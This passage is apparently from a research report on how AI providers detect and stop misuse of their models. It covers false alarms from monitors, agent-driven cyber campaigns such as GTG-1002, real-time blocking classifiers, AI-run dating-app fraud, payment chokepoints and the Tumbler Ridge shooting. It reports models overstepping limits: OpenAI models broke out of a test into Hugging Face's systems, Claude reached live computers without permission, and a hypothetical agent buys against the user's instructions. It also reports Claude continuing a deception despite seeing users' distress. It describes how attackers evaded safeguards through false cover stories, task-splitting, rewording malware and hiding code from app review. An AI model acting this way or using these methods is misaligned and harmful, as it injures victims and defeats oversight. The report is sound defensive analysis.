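Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined how detectors perform when attacks are rare. They studied agents hijacked by outsiders, not agents with malicious users, but the same arithmetic applies to both. In the eleven earlier evaluations they checked, attacks or other anomalies made up 16–86% of the test samples. If attacks made up 2% of sessions, one of their own detectors, with a respectable AUC of 0.88, would raise about 12 false alarms for each correct one. They also tested Meta's monitor AlignmentCheck, running it with two different models.

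The table applies the measured rates to the illustrative provider, where one session in 100,000 is harmful. The tests used different tasks, so the figures show the size of the problem but can't be used to rank the monitors.

| Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Correct flags at one in 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Illustrative monitor | 90% | 1% | 1 in 1,100 |
| Zhang and colleagues, every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 1 in 14,500 |
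| Zhang and colleagues, selected actions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 1 in 8,100 |
| Abbasi and colleagues, AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 1 in 19,000 |
| Abbasi and colleagues, AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 1 in 4,300 |

Real traffic may be easier to classify than these tests, because much of it looks nothing like an attack. The detector that would raise 12 false alarms for each real one flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of harder harmless runs. A provider with many professional security testers among its customers should expect more false alarms than one whose customers mostly write reports.

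Small tests can't establish the very low false-alarm rates that a provider needs. Another of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged none of 825 harmless runs, but that result ruled out only rates above about 0.4%, so the detector could still raise up to 40,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions. It also did no better than chance on a second benchmark, because it had learned quirks in how the first benchmark's creators generated their data rather than how a hijacked agent behaves.

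### The misuse that providers miss

Providers could learn more from their own traffic, and their public reports describe real cases that no benchmark can match. But these reports list only the misuse that providers caught, so readers can't tell what share of the total that is. A company that reports 100 cases may have caught 90% of about 111 or 1% of 10,000. If it reports 200 the next year, misuse may have doubled, or its monitors may have improved.

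Reports of little misuse are just as hard to interpret. Sumers and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that the most harmful behaviour they had seen in Claude's computer use, apart from activity by known testers, was a limited amount of advertising spam. Serious misuse may have been rare at the time, or the monitors may have missed it.

Sumers and colleagues consider it impractical, at the scale of modern AI services, to look for missed harm by checking sessions that no monitor flagged, and they worry about users' privacy. Such checks would also reveal very little about rare harms. In the illustrative example, the monitor misses ten harmful sessions among 9.9 million unflagged ones. Reviewers who read 10,000 of the unflagged sessions at random would have only about a 1% chance of finding even one of the ten.

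A provider can instead have testers pose as criminals and count how many its monitors catch. This gives a real detection rate, but only for the kinds of misuse the testers think of. The provider can also rerun past failures. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it believes, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. Such a test is useful, but it covers a failure that was already known.

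Victims and the police sometimes discover misuse that a provider missed. They are more likely to connect it to AI when an agent has left traces on the victim's systems than when a person has followed a chatbot's advice, so harmful advice that the provider missed is more likely to stay hidden. Providers' own monitoring may have a similar bias, because an agent's long record gives investigators more to find. Readers therefore can't conclude from the many agent cases in providers' reports that providers catch a larger share of agent misuse than of harmful advice. To compare the two, a provider would need to test its monitors on both, using the same criminal goals, and publish how often they caught each and their false-alarm rates.

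## Does watching the agent stop a cyberattack?

Watching an agent can stop a cyberattack, but in the best-documented cases the provider did not recognise the evidence soon enough and acted only after some victims had lost data. Cyberattacks should be the easiest harm to stop this way, because the agent can carry out the harmful act itself and the provider receives the results.

### The campaign of September 2025

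In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's agentic coding tool, in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in where it could, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, performing several operations per second at its peak.

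The human operators mostly reviewed and approved Claude's work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while an operator spent two to ten minutes checking the results and giving permission to continue. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent at most twenty minutes on it.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators lied to it, saying they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, told Congress in December 2025 that the group spread these tasks over many accounts and hid where its traffic came from (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).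 GTG-1002's attack on real victims used the same kind of task-splitting that benchmarks use to test monitors.

The attack went on long enough to trigger one of Anthropic's automated detection systems, and human investigators took over at once. According to Graham's written testimony, Anthropic detected the attack within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The group may therefore have kept some access to Claude for up to 24 days after its first attack, although it was losing accounts for the last ten. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, considered two weeks fast for a campaign this hard to detect, but argued that attacks now move much faster than detection.

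By the time Anthropic stepped in, a handful of the intrusions had succeeded and the group had taken data from some of its victims. There was also evidence that the group had given other teams its access to victims' networks. Closing a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a network, so those teams could carry on without Claude.

It is harder to say how much harm Anthropic prevented. Most of the attempted intrusions failed, but monitoring may not be the reason. Some targets were probably well defended, and Claude made the group's work harder by reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries. The bans did prevent the group from using those accounts against its next targets.

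The logs also helped the victims, because Claude had worked inside their systems and Anthropic could tell which organisations to warn. If the group had asked a chatbot for advice and done the hacking by hand, Anthropic might never have learned the victims' names. But the group might not have managed so many attacks that way. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude, with a single human operator, did the work of a ten-person team.

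### Three campaigns from 2026

The Russian espionage group that stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, relied on Claude to keep its malware from being detected. When a security product detected the malware, agents rewrote it until the product could no longer detect it. Defenders normally slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, and Anthropic warns that this kind of automatic repair could make the attackers faster than the defenders. But each repair needed a model, so a ban stops the repairs until the group finds another model, which gives security companies time to catch up.

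A ban can't undo what has already happened. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, took mail records from at least eight, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Some of its scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and collected files with nobody present, and any job that didn't call Claude could have continued after the ban.

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for a group of criminals it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and used that access to steal data from roughly 200 of its customers. The same person then collected more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens, which let the holder into an account without a password, from over 40 organisations. This took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of it.

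Once the tokens had been copied, the thief no longer needed an agent, but the victims could still cancel the tokens if somebody told them in time. Anthropic says it banned the accounts and contacted victims and the authorities. In a theft like this, warning the victims may prevent more harm than banning the accounts.

The operators of GTG-10007 spoke Chinese, and two of them were undergraduates. Anthropic calls part of their operation an exploit foundry. An exploit is a program or method that takes advantage of a software flaw. The group used agents to search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, write exploits for those flaws, and test the exploits on its own copies of the products. One workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

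A provider watching this work would see a lot of activity but no victim, because the group ran its tests in its own laboratory. Security researchers do much the same before they report a flaw to the manufacturer. The group's other activities made its purpose clearer. It had targeted about 50 organisations, taken student data from an education company and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group could keep any finished exploits it had saved.

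"Disrupted" can therefore describe quite different results. The provider could see the harmful act in the token theft, while in the exploit foundry it could see tools being made for harmful acts that might come later. GTG-20006 both carried out harmful acts and made tools, and its agents maintained the tools after it had used them.

### Attacks that take hours

A GTG-50014 affiliate also carried out the cloud intrusion that went from a stolen token to full control in about three hours. Anthropic doesn't say how soon it noticed that intrusion. The closest comparison is the stolen API key, which the criminals used for roughly three weeks, about 170 times as long as the cloud takeover took. But the two figures come from different parts of the operation, and how long a stolen key works depends on its owner as well as the provider.

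GTG-1002 allows a better comparison. If a single intrusion followed both of Anthropic's examples, from finding the weakness to extracting the database, it would take about 3 to 10.5 hours, including the human reviews. If a provider took two weeks to detect a campaign, an attacker working without a break could repeat that sequence between 32 and 107 times before the provider began to investigate. The real group managed only a handful of successful intrusions, partly because its operators kept Chinese office hours and took lunch breaks, a pattern that also helped Anthropic work out where they were.

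Google found a similar problem in an attack that took under six hours to plan, build and run, according to ITPro. In *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, Riley (2026) reports that a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there, using an AI coding chatbot and some written instructions. The agents stole thousands of passwords and other credentials. They dealt with technical problems themselves, and their traffic appeared to come from the victim. The article quotes a warning that criminals will move to attacks "faster than we can respond to".

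Investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, traced this campaign. They work from evidence the attacker leaves on victims' systems, so they can investigate an attack even if no AI provider noticed it, but usually only after it has happened.

Providers sometimes act before an attack begins. Riley also describes an alleged Chinese espionage group that used Google's Gemini model to design an automated system for the early stages of an intrusion. The group got no further than trying to build it, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. Google had time to act because the group was still making its tool. An attacker who downloads a finished tool can skip this stage, and Anthropic found several groups using publicly available attack frameworks or versions of them.

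Late enforcement can still protect some targets, because attackers usually have more than one victim. If a group plans to attack one organisation a day for 30 days and the provider stops it after the tenth attack, the last 20 organisations may escape, but not the first ten. Whether enforcement worked therefore depends on whether one counts campaigns or victims, since a provider could eventually stop every campaign and still fail to protect most of the targets.

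### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

The most striking campaigns may give a misleading picture of ordinary misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a much larger group, 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify, so the sample isn't random and probably favours people who did a lot of their work through Claude.

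The researchers wrote a summary of their observations for each account and matched them to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers operate. This produced 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Because the points are added, an account can score highly even if nobody has found a victim. The score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

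Some of the results are in the table. An account can appear in several rows.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---:|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help making artefacts, which they could later use without Anthropic seeing. Even the 55.9% who sought help collecting data may include many such users, because a program that copies files can be classified as data collection whether Claude runs it or only writes it.

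An attacker moving between machines, by contrast, is usually already inside the victim's network and has to respond to what is there. Only 54 accounts used AI for this, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues found that no other technique distinguished high-risk users so well. Part of the gap, however, arises because the scoring gives extra weight to techniques such as this one. Comparing the accounts by number of victims or amount of stolen data would have given stronger evidence.

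About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, but this doesn't show that agents carried out most of the attacks, because a coding agent can write malware without accessing a victim's systems. Even if all 54 accounts that moved through networks used Claude Code, they would make up only about 8% of its users in the study.

This may help explain another of the study's findings. There was no statistically significant difference in risk scores between people who used only the chatbot, only the API or only agentic coding tools. Their requests to the model and the software they built around it were better indicators of how dangerous they were than their choice of product. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. It stood out because it had linked the techniques so that Claude could move from one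 to the next.

Live operations also seem increasingly common. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to this rise. Requests related to exploring the accounts on a compromised system increased by 8.9%, while those for developing capabilities fell by 12%.

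If the trend is real, it partly supports the claim that agents are easier to police, because more attackers are bringing their victims' systems into the provider's view, giving it more chances to recognise and interrupt the harm. But these attackers are also doing more dangerous things and leaving the provider less time to act. The larger group that uses AI to make tools stays mostly out of the provider's sight once the tools are finished.

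### Blocking requests in real time

The obvious answer to late detection is to check each request before the model responds. Anthropic does this on its most capable models with classifiers that can block a request automatically. In its account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited uses** help attackers far more than defenders. They include writing ransomware and removing stolen data from its owner's devices. The classifiers should block all of these.
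- **High-risk dual uses** include breaking into systems, moving through networks and developing exploits. Professional testers do these things with permission, but Anthropic blocks them until it has better ways to identify legitimate users.
- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, are more often defensive. Anthropic allows many of them but still blocks a large fraction.
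- **Benign uses** include fixing known flaws and analysing logs. Anthropic means to allow these, although the classifiers block some by mistake.

The last two categories contain what Anthropic calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers catch more attacks but also block more legitimate work. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

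The Fable 5 rules would make GTG-1002's cover story much less useful. The group claimed to be testing defences, and a monitor that judged each task on its own had little evidence that this was false. Under the rules, Claude shouldn't carry out an intrusion even for someone who might really be a tester. Its help would depend on whether Anthropic has verified the customer rather than on how believable the story is.

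Anthropic verifies users through a separate scheme, the *Cyber Verification Program*, which offers approved users three levels of access. An independent researcher can apply for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware. Only organisations can apply for the level that allows authorised intrusions, and they must prove they do this work professionally. Anthropic aims to decide those applications within two weeks but says they currently take longer. Even the highest level doesn't permit extortion or the mass destruction of data.

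Approved accounts are attractive to thieves, so the programme also has security rules. For example, organisations must replace their API keys at least every seven days, which would have cut short the three weeks of access that GTG-50014 got from one stolen key. In most cases, customers must also let Anthropic retain their data, because a verified tester can still misuse the access and Anthropic may need those records to detect it.

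Blocking works particularly well against agents that need many prohibited steps. Suppose someone who needs a single dangerous answer can get a disguised request past the classifier 80% of the time. If an intrusion needs ten such requests and each result is independent, all ten get through only about 11% of the time (0.8^10). But an attacker can reword a blocked request and try again, and a trick, or jailbreak, that works on every kind of request would get all ten steps through. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks treats those that work on many tasks as more severe, partly because they are more likely to cover every step of an attack.

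Real-time blocking can also hinder attacks that people carry out themselves. The classifiers detect what a request is for, so they can block a request for ransomware whether the user wants the agent to launch it or plans to do so by hand. This benefits the public, because most of the 832 accounts sought help with making tools. But as a provider gets better at refusing to produce harmful advice and artefacts, watching an agent use them adds less protection.

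The safeguards aren't limited to Fable. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes automatic blocking of prohibited and high-risk requests on those models too. But the safeguards work only where the provider turns them on. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that Claude models reached real computers without permission in three cybersecurity tests. Researchers had deliberately switched off the normal cyber safeguards, and a third party's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Nobody in these tests wanted to harm the computers' owners, but running the models through Anthropic's systems wasn't enough to prevent the access. Anthropic has since added real-time monitoring.

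### No detected attacks on the strongest models

In the cyber operations it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable model classes. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus instead. One would expect this if the safeguards on the stronger models worked.

It might have found nothing for other reasons. Anthropic released Mythos in April, so attackers could have used it for at most about five of the nine months. Access was also limited, since Anthropic first studied the model's offensive abilities with selected partners before offering it more widely. Some attackers may not have needed a stronger model, since Opus and Sonnet were already helping them break into companies within hours. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed.

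At least one group did want something stronger. A Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get into a Claude model before its release, and all of them failed. In a related campaign, the group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The failed attempts are good evidence that access controls can keep a determined attacker away from a model, but we learn little from them about how well the classifiers would have worked if the group had got in.

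The number of blocked attempts would be more informative. The absence of successful attacks would be a strong result if the classifiers had turned away thousands of attackers who tried Fable, but it would mean much less if hardly anyone had tried. Tests in which hired attackers try to complete whole intrusions would also help, particularly if the attackers could spread the work over many accounts, as GTG-1002 did.

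Stopping every attack that uses the strongest models might not reduce the total number of attacks by as much, because an attacker blocked on Fable can try a weaker model or another company's. The safeguards would still prevent the attacks that only Fable could carry out, and these may become the most important ones as models improve. But attacks like those of GTG-50014 didn't need Fable, so a provider has to protect its older models too.

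### Autonomy and severity

Anthropic describes autonomy and harm as "separate axes" and warns against assuming that the most autonomous attacks are the worst. Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but the severity of a breach depends on many other things, such as whose data the attacker reaches. A human directed every step in several of the most serious breaches in Anthropic's 2026 report.

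A provider can still see an attack when a person directs it. If the person tells Claude to run one command, reads the result and then asks for the next, the provider receives much the same evidence as if an agent had chosen both commands itself. GTG-20006 worked partly this way, with a human making each targeting decision while Claude ran commands on victims' systems. The provider can no longer see the attack when the person types the commands into the victim's system without Claude.

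A monitor that looks mainly for signs of autonomy could therefore miss some of the worst attacks. GTG-1002's speed, several operations per second, helped Anthropic confirm that an AI was doing the work, but a patient spy who approves every command does not need to work that fast. The slower pace would at least give the provider more time to intervene, if the provider recognised what the spy was doing.

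Autonomy affects the number of victims more directly. When an attack requires less labour, organisations that criminals would once have ignored become worth attacking. Anthropic expects more such attacks, with less human attention to each. A provider could stop many of them and still miss the few human-directed breaches that do the most damage.

The most autonomous attack reported so far doesn't appear to have been the most severe. In September 2026, Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets, but by November it had. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attackers' AI system studied newly released software fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired and attacked organisations that hadn't installed them, with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. Data on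 the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

The attackers had given up stealth for speed, and their tools left investigators plenty of traces. An AI provider would have seen less, because the attackers' system combined leading commercial models with others running on their own machines. A provider could have seen only the steps they chose to send it.

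## Who can see and stop fraud when AI is involved?

Banks, card networks and cryptocurrency exchanges are often better placed than AI providers to stop fraud. Most fraud ends in a payment, and these companies can see the payment whether a person or an AI agent makes it. In many frauds, the victim sends the money to the criminal, and the AI provider sees at most the lies that came first. The provider may see more of a cyberattack, because an agent may carry out the harmful act itself through the provider's servers.

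### The dating apps

A Chinese studio that Anthropic calls GTG-15001 used Claude to pose as people on its dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person.

The apps targeted users in the United States, who had a quota of messages and matches and bought coins in the app to pay for more. About three-quarters of the profiles they saw were Claude personas. The rest belonged to real people, who made the apps look genuine. The studio paid them for each message, video call and social media follow. It told Claude never to reveal that it was automated and to deflect requests for video calls. The studio's software also invented likes and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

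Anthropic's systems processed every message Claude wrote, but the conversations looked like ordinary role-play, so logging them was not enough to recognise the fraud. The promise of real people was in the advertising, and the profit came from selling coins. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress, but stayed in character.

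The studio also worked to get past the app stores. Apple and Google review apps before listing them, so the studio built a component that ran only during review. The studio also varied the code of its apps to stop the stores from linking them. It could hide a built-in browser from reviewers, and that browser sent payments to outside processors. A processor would then see somebody buying coins from a dating app, which is ordinary and legal.

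Each company therefore had only part of the evidence. Anthropic could see that an AI was writing the messages, the app stores could read the promise that everyone was human, and the payment processors could see where the money went. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with Apple, Google and other AI companies. The sharing may do more good than the ban, because the studio can replace Claude with another model behind the same profiles but would have to find its customers again if it lost its place in the app stores.

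Anthropic compares this operation to one from 2025, in which somebody ran a bot on the messaging service Telegram that wrote dating messages for other scammers to use. In the 2025 operation, people did the deceiving with an AI's help, so the provider could see the messages its AI wrote but not necessarily the victims' replies. In the dating apps, where the AI itself acted, the provider received both sides of the conversation. This gave it better evidence, although it still needed information from outside the chats to interpret them.

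### Banks as chokepoints

The idea of fighting online crime through payments is older than AI agents. In a study of email spam, researchers tried to place 120 orders with shops advertised in spam, which sold goods such as herbal remedies, imitation watches and software, and traced the bank behind each sale. Card payments were authorised for 76 orders, and only 13 banks handled them. According to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), three banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis provided the payment infrastructure for 95% of product spam. This figure is based on spam volume, not sales, so the three banks' share of the money may have been different.

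The banks mattered because spammers could replace almost everything else cheaply. A new domain name could cost less than a dollar, and new web hosting was available on demand, but a new account for accepting card payments took days or weeks to set up. The researchers proposed that American banks blacklist the banks identified in the study and refuse certain card payments to them. They thought the blacklist could be updated faster than spammers could open new accounts.

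Virus Bulletin warned that closing the three banks wouldn't by itself end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, many sellers had changed banks, but only one of the banks was new to the study. That suggests sellers had few alternatives, but the researchers never tried a blacklist, so we don't know how sellers would have coped with one.

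Scammers can replace a language model or a web host more easily than a bank. A scammer who loses access to one model can write much the same messages with another, but can't make money from the scam without a way to collect payments.

### What cryptocurrency changed

Cryptocurrency has weakened this chokepoint. A scammer who takes cryptocurrency doesn't need a bank that accepts card payments, and the victim's bank can't reverse the transfer. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, describes scam centres, largely in Southeast Asia, that use fake romances and friendships to draw people into fake investments. Professional launderers move the proceeds through money mules, who let criminals use their accounts. The launderers also send stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, to exchanges outside the United States.

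But victims often have to get the money out of a bank first. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them* (2026) reports that victims typically empty their checking and savings accounts, sell investments and retirement funds, and then borrow against their homes, on credit cards and through personal loans. Banks and similar institutions reported about $6.4 billion in suspected scam activity and often saw these warning signs.

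The best place to stop the money may therefore now be the victim's bank rather than the criminal's. Intervening there is harder, because the victim wants to make the payment and may lie about what it is for.

FinCEN analysed 33,904 reports from September 2023 to the end of 2025, covering about $12.7 billion, or roughly $375,000 per report. The total isn't a measure of losses, because the reports describe suspicions and two firms may report the same money. FinCEN didn't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't in its announcement, but a bank that notices a customer emptying a retirement account doesn't need to know whether AI was involved.

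Stablecoins may offer another place to stop fraud, because a company issues them. A US rule proposed in April 2026 would give issuers anti-money-laundering and sanctions duties, according to the consultancy BDO. The final rule is due to take effect by 18 January 2027.

### Reporting a payment and stopping it

US regulations already require financial companies to report suspicious payments. eCFR's *§ 1020.320 Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* covers every bank, and eCFR's *§ 1022.320 Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions* covers businesses such as money transmitters. The duty concerns the transaction, so it applies whether a person or an agent started the payment.

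A report doesn't stop a payment, however. Under the rules of the FDIC, which supervises many US banks, a bank has 30 days to file a report after it first detects the relevant facts, or up to 60 if it hasn't identified a suspect. If the violation is still going on, the bank must also telephone the authorities immediately. To protect the customer, the bank has to hold the payment or help recover the money quickly. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program shares intelligence with foreign counterparts and encourages them to stop fraudulent transfers and return the money.

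Banks struggle with too many reports, much as AI providers struggle with false alarms. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Offers Relief to Banks on 'Overwhelming' SARs Filings* (2025) describes guidance that eased some of the reporting requirements so that banks would file fewer unnecessary reports. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a wider reform that would let institutions focus on higher-risk activity.

FinCEN encourages financial institutions to share their suspicions with each other, and US law protects them from liability when they do so under its information-sharing scheme. The September announcement was for banks, casinos, insurers and other financial businesses, not AI providers. A bank may know where a victim's money went while an AI provider holds the messages that persuaded the victim to send it, and these arrangements do little to combine this information.

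### When an agent makes the payment

An agent's payment can be easy to trace even if the user didn't authorise it. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the payment service has the charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. Every record may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task the user set.

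This can happen because users often give agents standing permission. The agent holds an access token, a piece of data that lets software use an account, and the user may have approved it weeks earlier. The retailer receives a valid token and completes the sale without seeing the instruction the agent followed.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has allowed. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how an agent can buy something while the user is away:

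1. The agent turns the user's request into limits, such as one shirt for less than $30.
2. A screen that runs ordinary code, rather than an AI model, shows the limits to the user for approval. The resulting mandates include the agent's digital key, so that only this agent can use them.
3. The merchant sends the agent a signed description of the basket and its price.
4. The agent signs one mandate for the merchant, covering the basket, and another for the payment companies, covering the payment. A digital fingerprint ties both to that basket.
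5. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase is within the limits, and return signed receipts.

If the user is present, they approve the final purchase themselves. In Luitel's example, the user would not have approved a mandate to buy a shirt, so a merchant that required an approved mandate would have refused the order. A merchant that still accepted the old access token would have sold the shirt.

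The companies involved keep different records:

| Company | What it can record | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's provider | The instruction, the agent's steps, both mandates and both receipts | The user's payments outside the agent |
| Merchant | The basket, the mandate for it and the receipt | The user's full instruction |
| Bank, card network or payment processor | The payment, the mandate for it and the receipt | The conversation that led to it |

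The company that runs a shopping agent may also rent the agent's model from another company. The model's provider then receives the agent's requests but may never hold the mandates.

Luitel points out that AP2 doesn't specify who bears a loss, how long companies must keep their records or how anyone would retrieve them. Under the AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill, agents with authority to act for users would generally have to keep real-time records, but the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence linking different companies' records. The US standards agency, NIST, is working on how agents can prove their authority. Its draft plan starts with agents inside organisations and for now leaves out those from untrusted outside sources, so the work probably won't cover consumers' shopping agents, which deal with many companies, until later.

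Payment companies are developing "know your agent" checks, meant to establish which agent is paying and for whom. Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, reports that Visa and Mastercard are working on a shared protocol with Ant International, a payments company. Daly (2026), in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, describes pilots by Visa, J.P. Morgan's Kinexys and two other companies. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa has also released a new version of its wallet for agents, which verifies them using payment credentials.

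Mandates and identity checks should help most when a thief's agent tries to use somebody else's card. The thief can't approve a mandate as the card's owner without taking over the owner's account or device. But where merchants still accept ordinary card payments, the thief can have the agent type the stolen number into the checkout page, as a person would.

The checks do much less for someone a scammer has deceived, because that person does mean to pay. If a victim tells a shopping agent to buy coins for a fake dating app, the mandate will be valid. It proves that the victim agreed to the purchase but not that the seller told the truth, and it could make the payment harder to dispute.

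### What an agent adds

When an AI runs the deception, its provider may be able to find the victims before they pay. A bank that questions a customer's payment has found one victim, and may find others who paid the same account. A provider that recognised one of GTG-15001's personas could look for thousands of other personas and the people talking to them. The provider has much less to search when a human scammer asks a chatbot for a few persuasive lines.

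How much this helps depends on how much fraud the payment companies already stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they stop 30% of the payments in a type of scam, and that the AI provider has a 20% chance of recognising each operation and shutting it down before anyone pays. If the two work independently and the scammers don't switch to another model, together they prevent 44% of the losses on average (1 − 0.7 × 0.8), which is 14 percentage points more than the payment companies alone. If the scammers only took advice from the AI and the provider's chance fell to 5%, the provider would add 3.5 points.

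The provider adds less protection as the banks improve. Suppose it has a 20% chance of stopping a payment that the banks miss. If the banks stopped 90% of the payments, the provider would stop another 2%, but if they stopped 10%, it would stop another 18%. Watching agents should therefore be most useful against scams that banks find hard to stop, which may include many that end in cryptocurrency.

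Seeing what an AI does helps less when the AI only makes a tool for fraud. One of the criminals whom Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters used a stolen API key to keep developing an online shop for stolen payment-card records. Anthropic could see some of that work. But the shop's customers don't need an AI to use the cards, so merchants and card companies are the ones with a chance to stop those purchases.

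## What does a provider see before a violent act or a weapons purchase?

An AI provider may read what a person says they intend to do before an act of violence, but it can't see the act itself and needs somebody else to stop it. A scammer usually has to collect money through a bank or an exchange, while someone who attacks a school doesn't need any company's servers on the day. If agents are easier to police because their work passes through the provider, we would expect providers to see almost nothing of this kind of harm.

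About eight months before one of Canada's deadliest mass shootings, OpenAI noticed the attacker's use of ChatGPT, its chatbot.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). OpenAI had detected her account and banned it in June 2025 but did not tell the police. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company has admitted her use of ChatGPT was concerning enough for a ban, which she got round by opening a second account. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since apologised.

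*OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that survivors allege OpenAI knew the shooter was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a more specific allegation, that some staff recommended alerting the police and the company's global affairs team overruled them. OpenAI denies these claims.

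Families of the victims filed the first seven lawsuits, and teachers, students and other witnesses filed another 30 in September 2026, all in a federal court in California. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province also sued on 21 September. Its complaint also alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

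OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the survivors' and families' lawsuits. According to Weichel, it argues that courts in British Columbia should hear them because the witnesses and records are there and the shooting raises questions about the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. A ruling on where to hold a trial might not settle whether OpenAI should have called the police. But the institutions OpenAI lists are also the ones that might have been able to intervene. For example, police can visit a house and doctors can assess a patient, while OpenAI itself could only close an account.

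A ban doesn't stop a person who can carry on without AI, and the provider can lose sight of what that person is doing. OpenAI says that when it bans somebody, it may also ban their other accounts and take steps to detect new ones, but in this case it failed to stop a second account.

OpenAI therefore saw enough to ban the user, but to prevent harm it also had to judge what she meant to do and tell someone who could act.

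### When OpenAI tells the police

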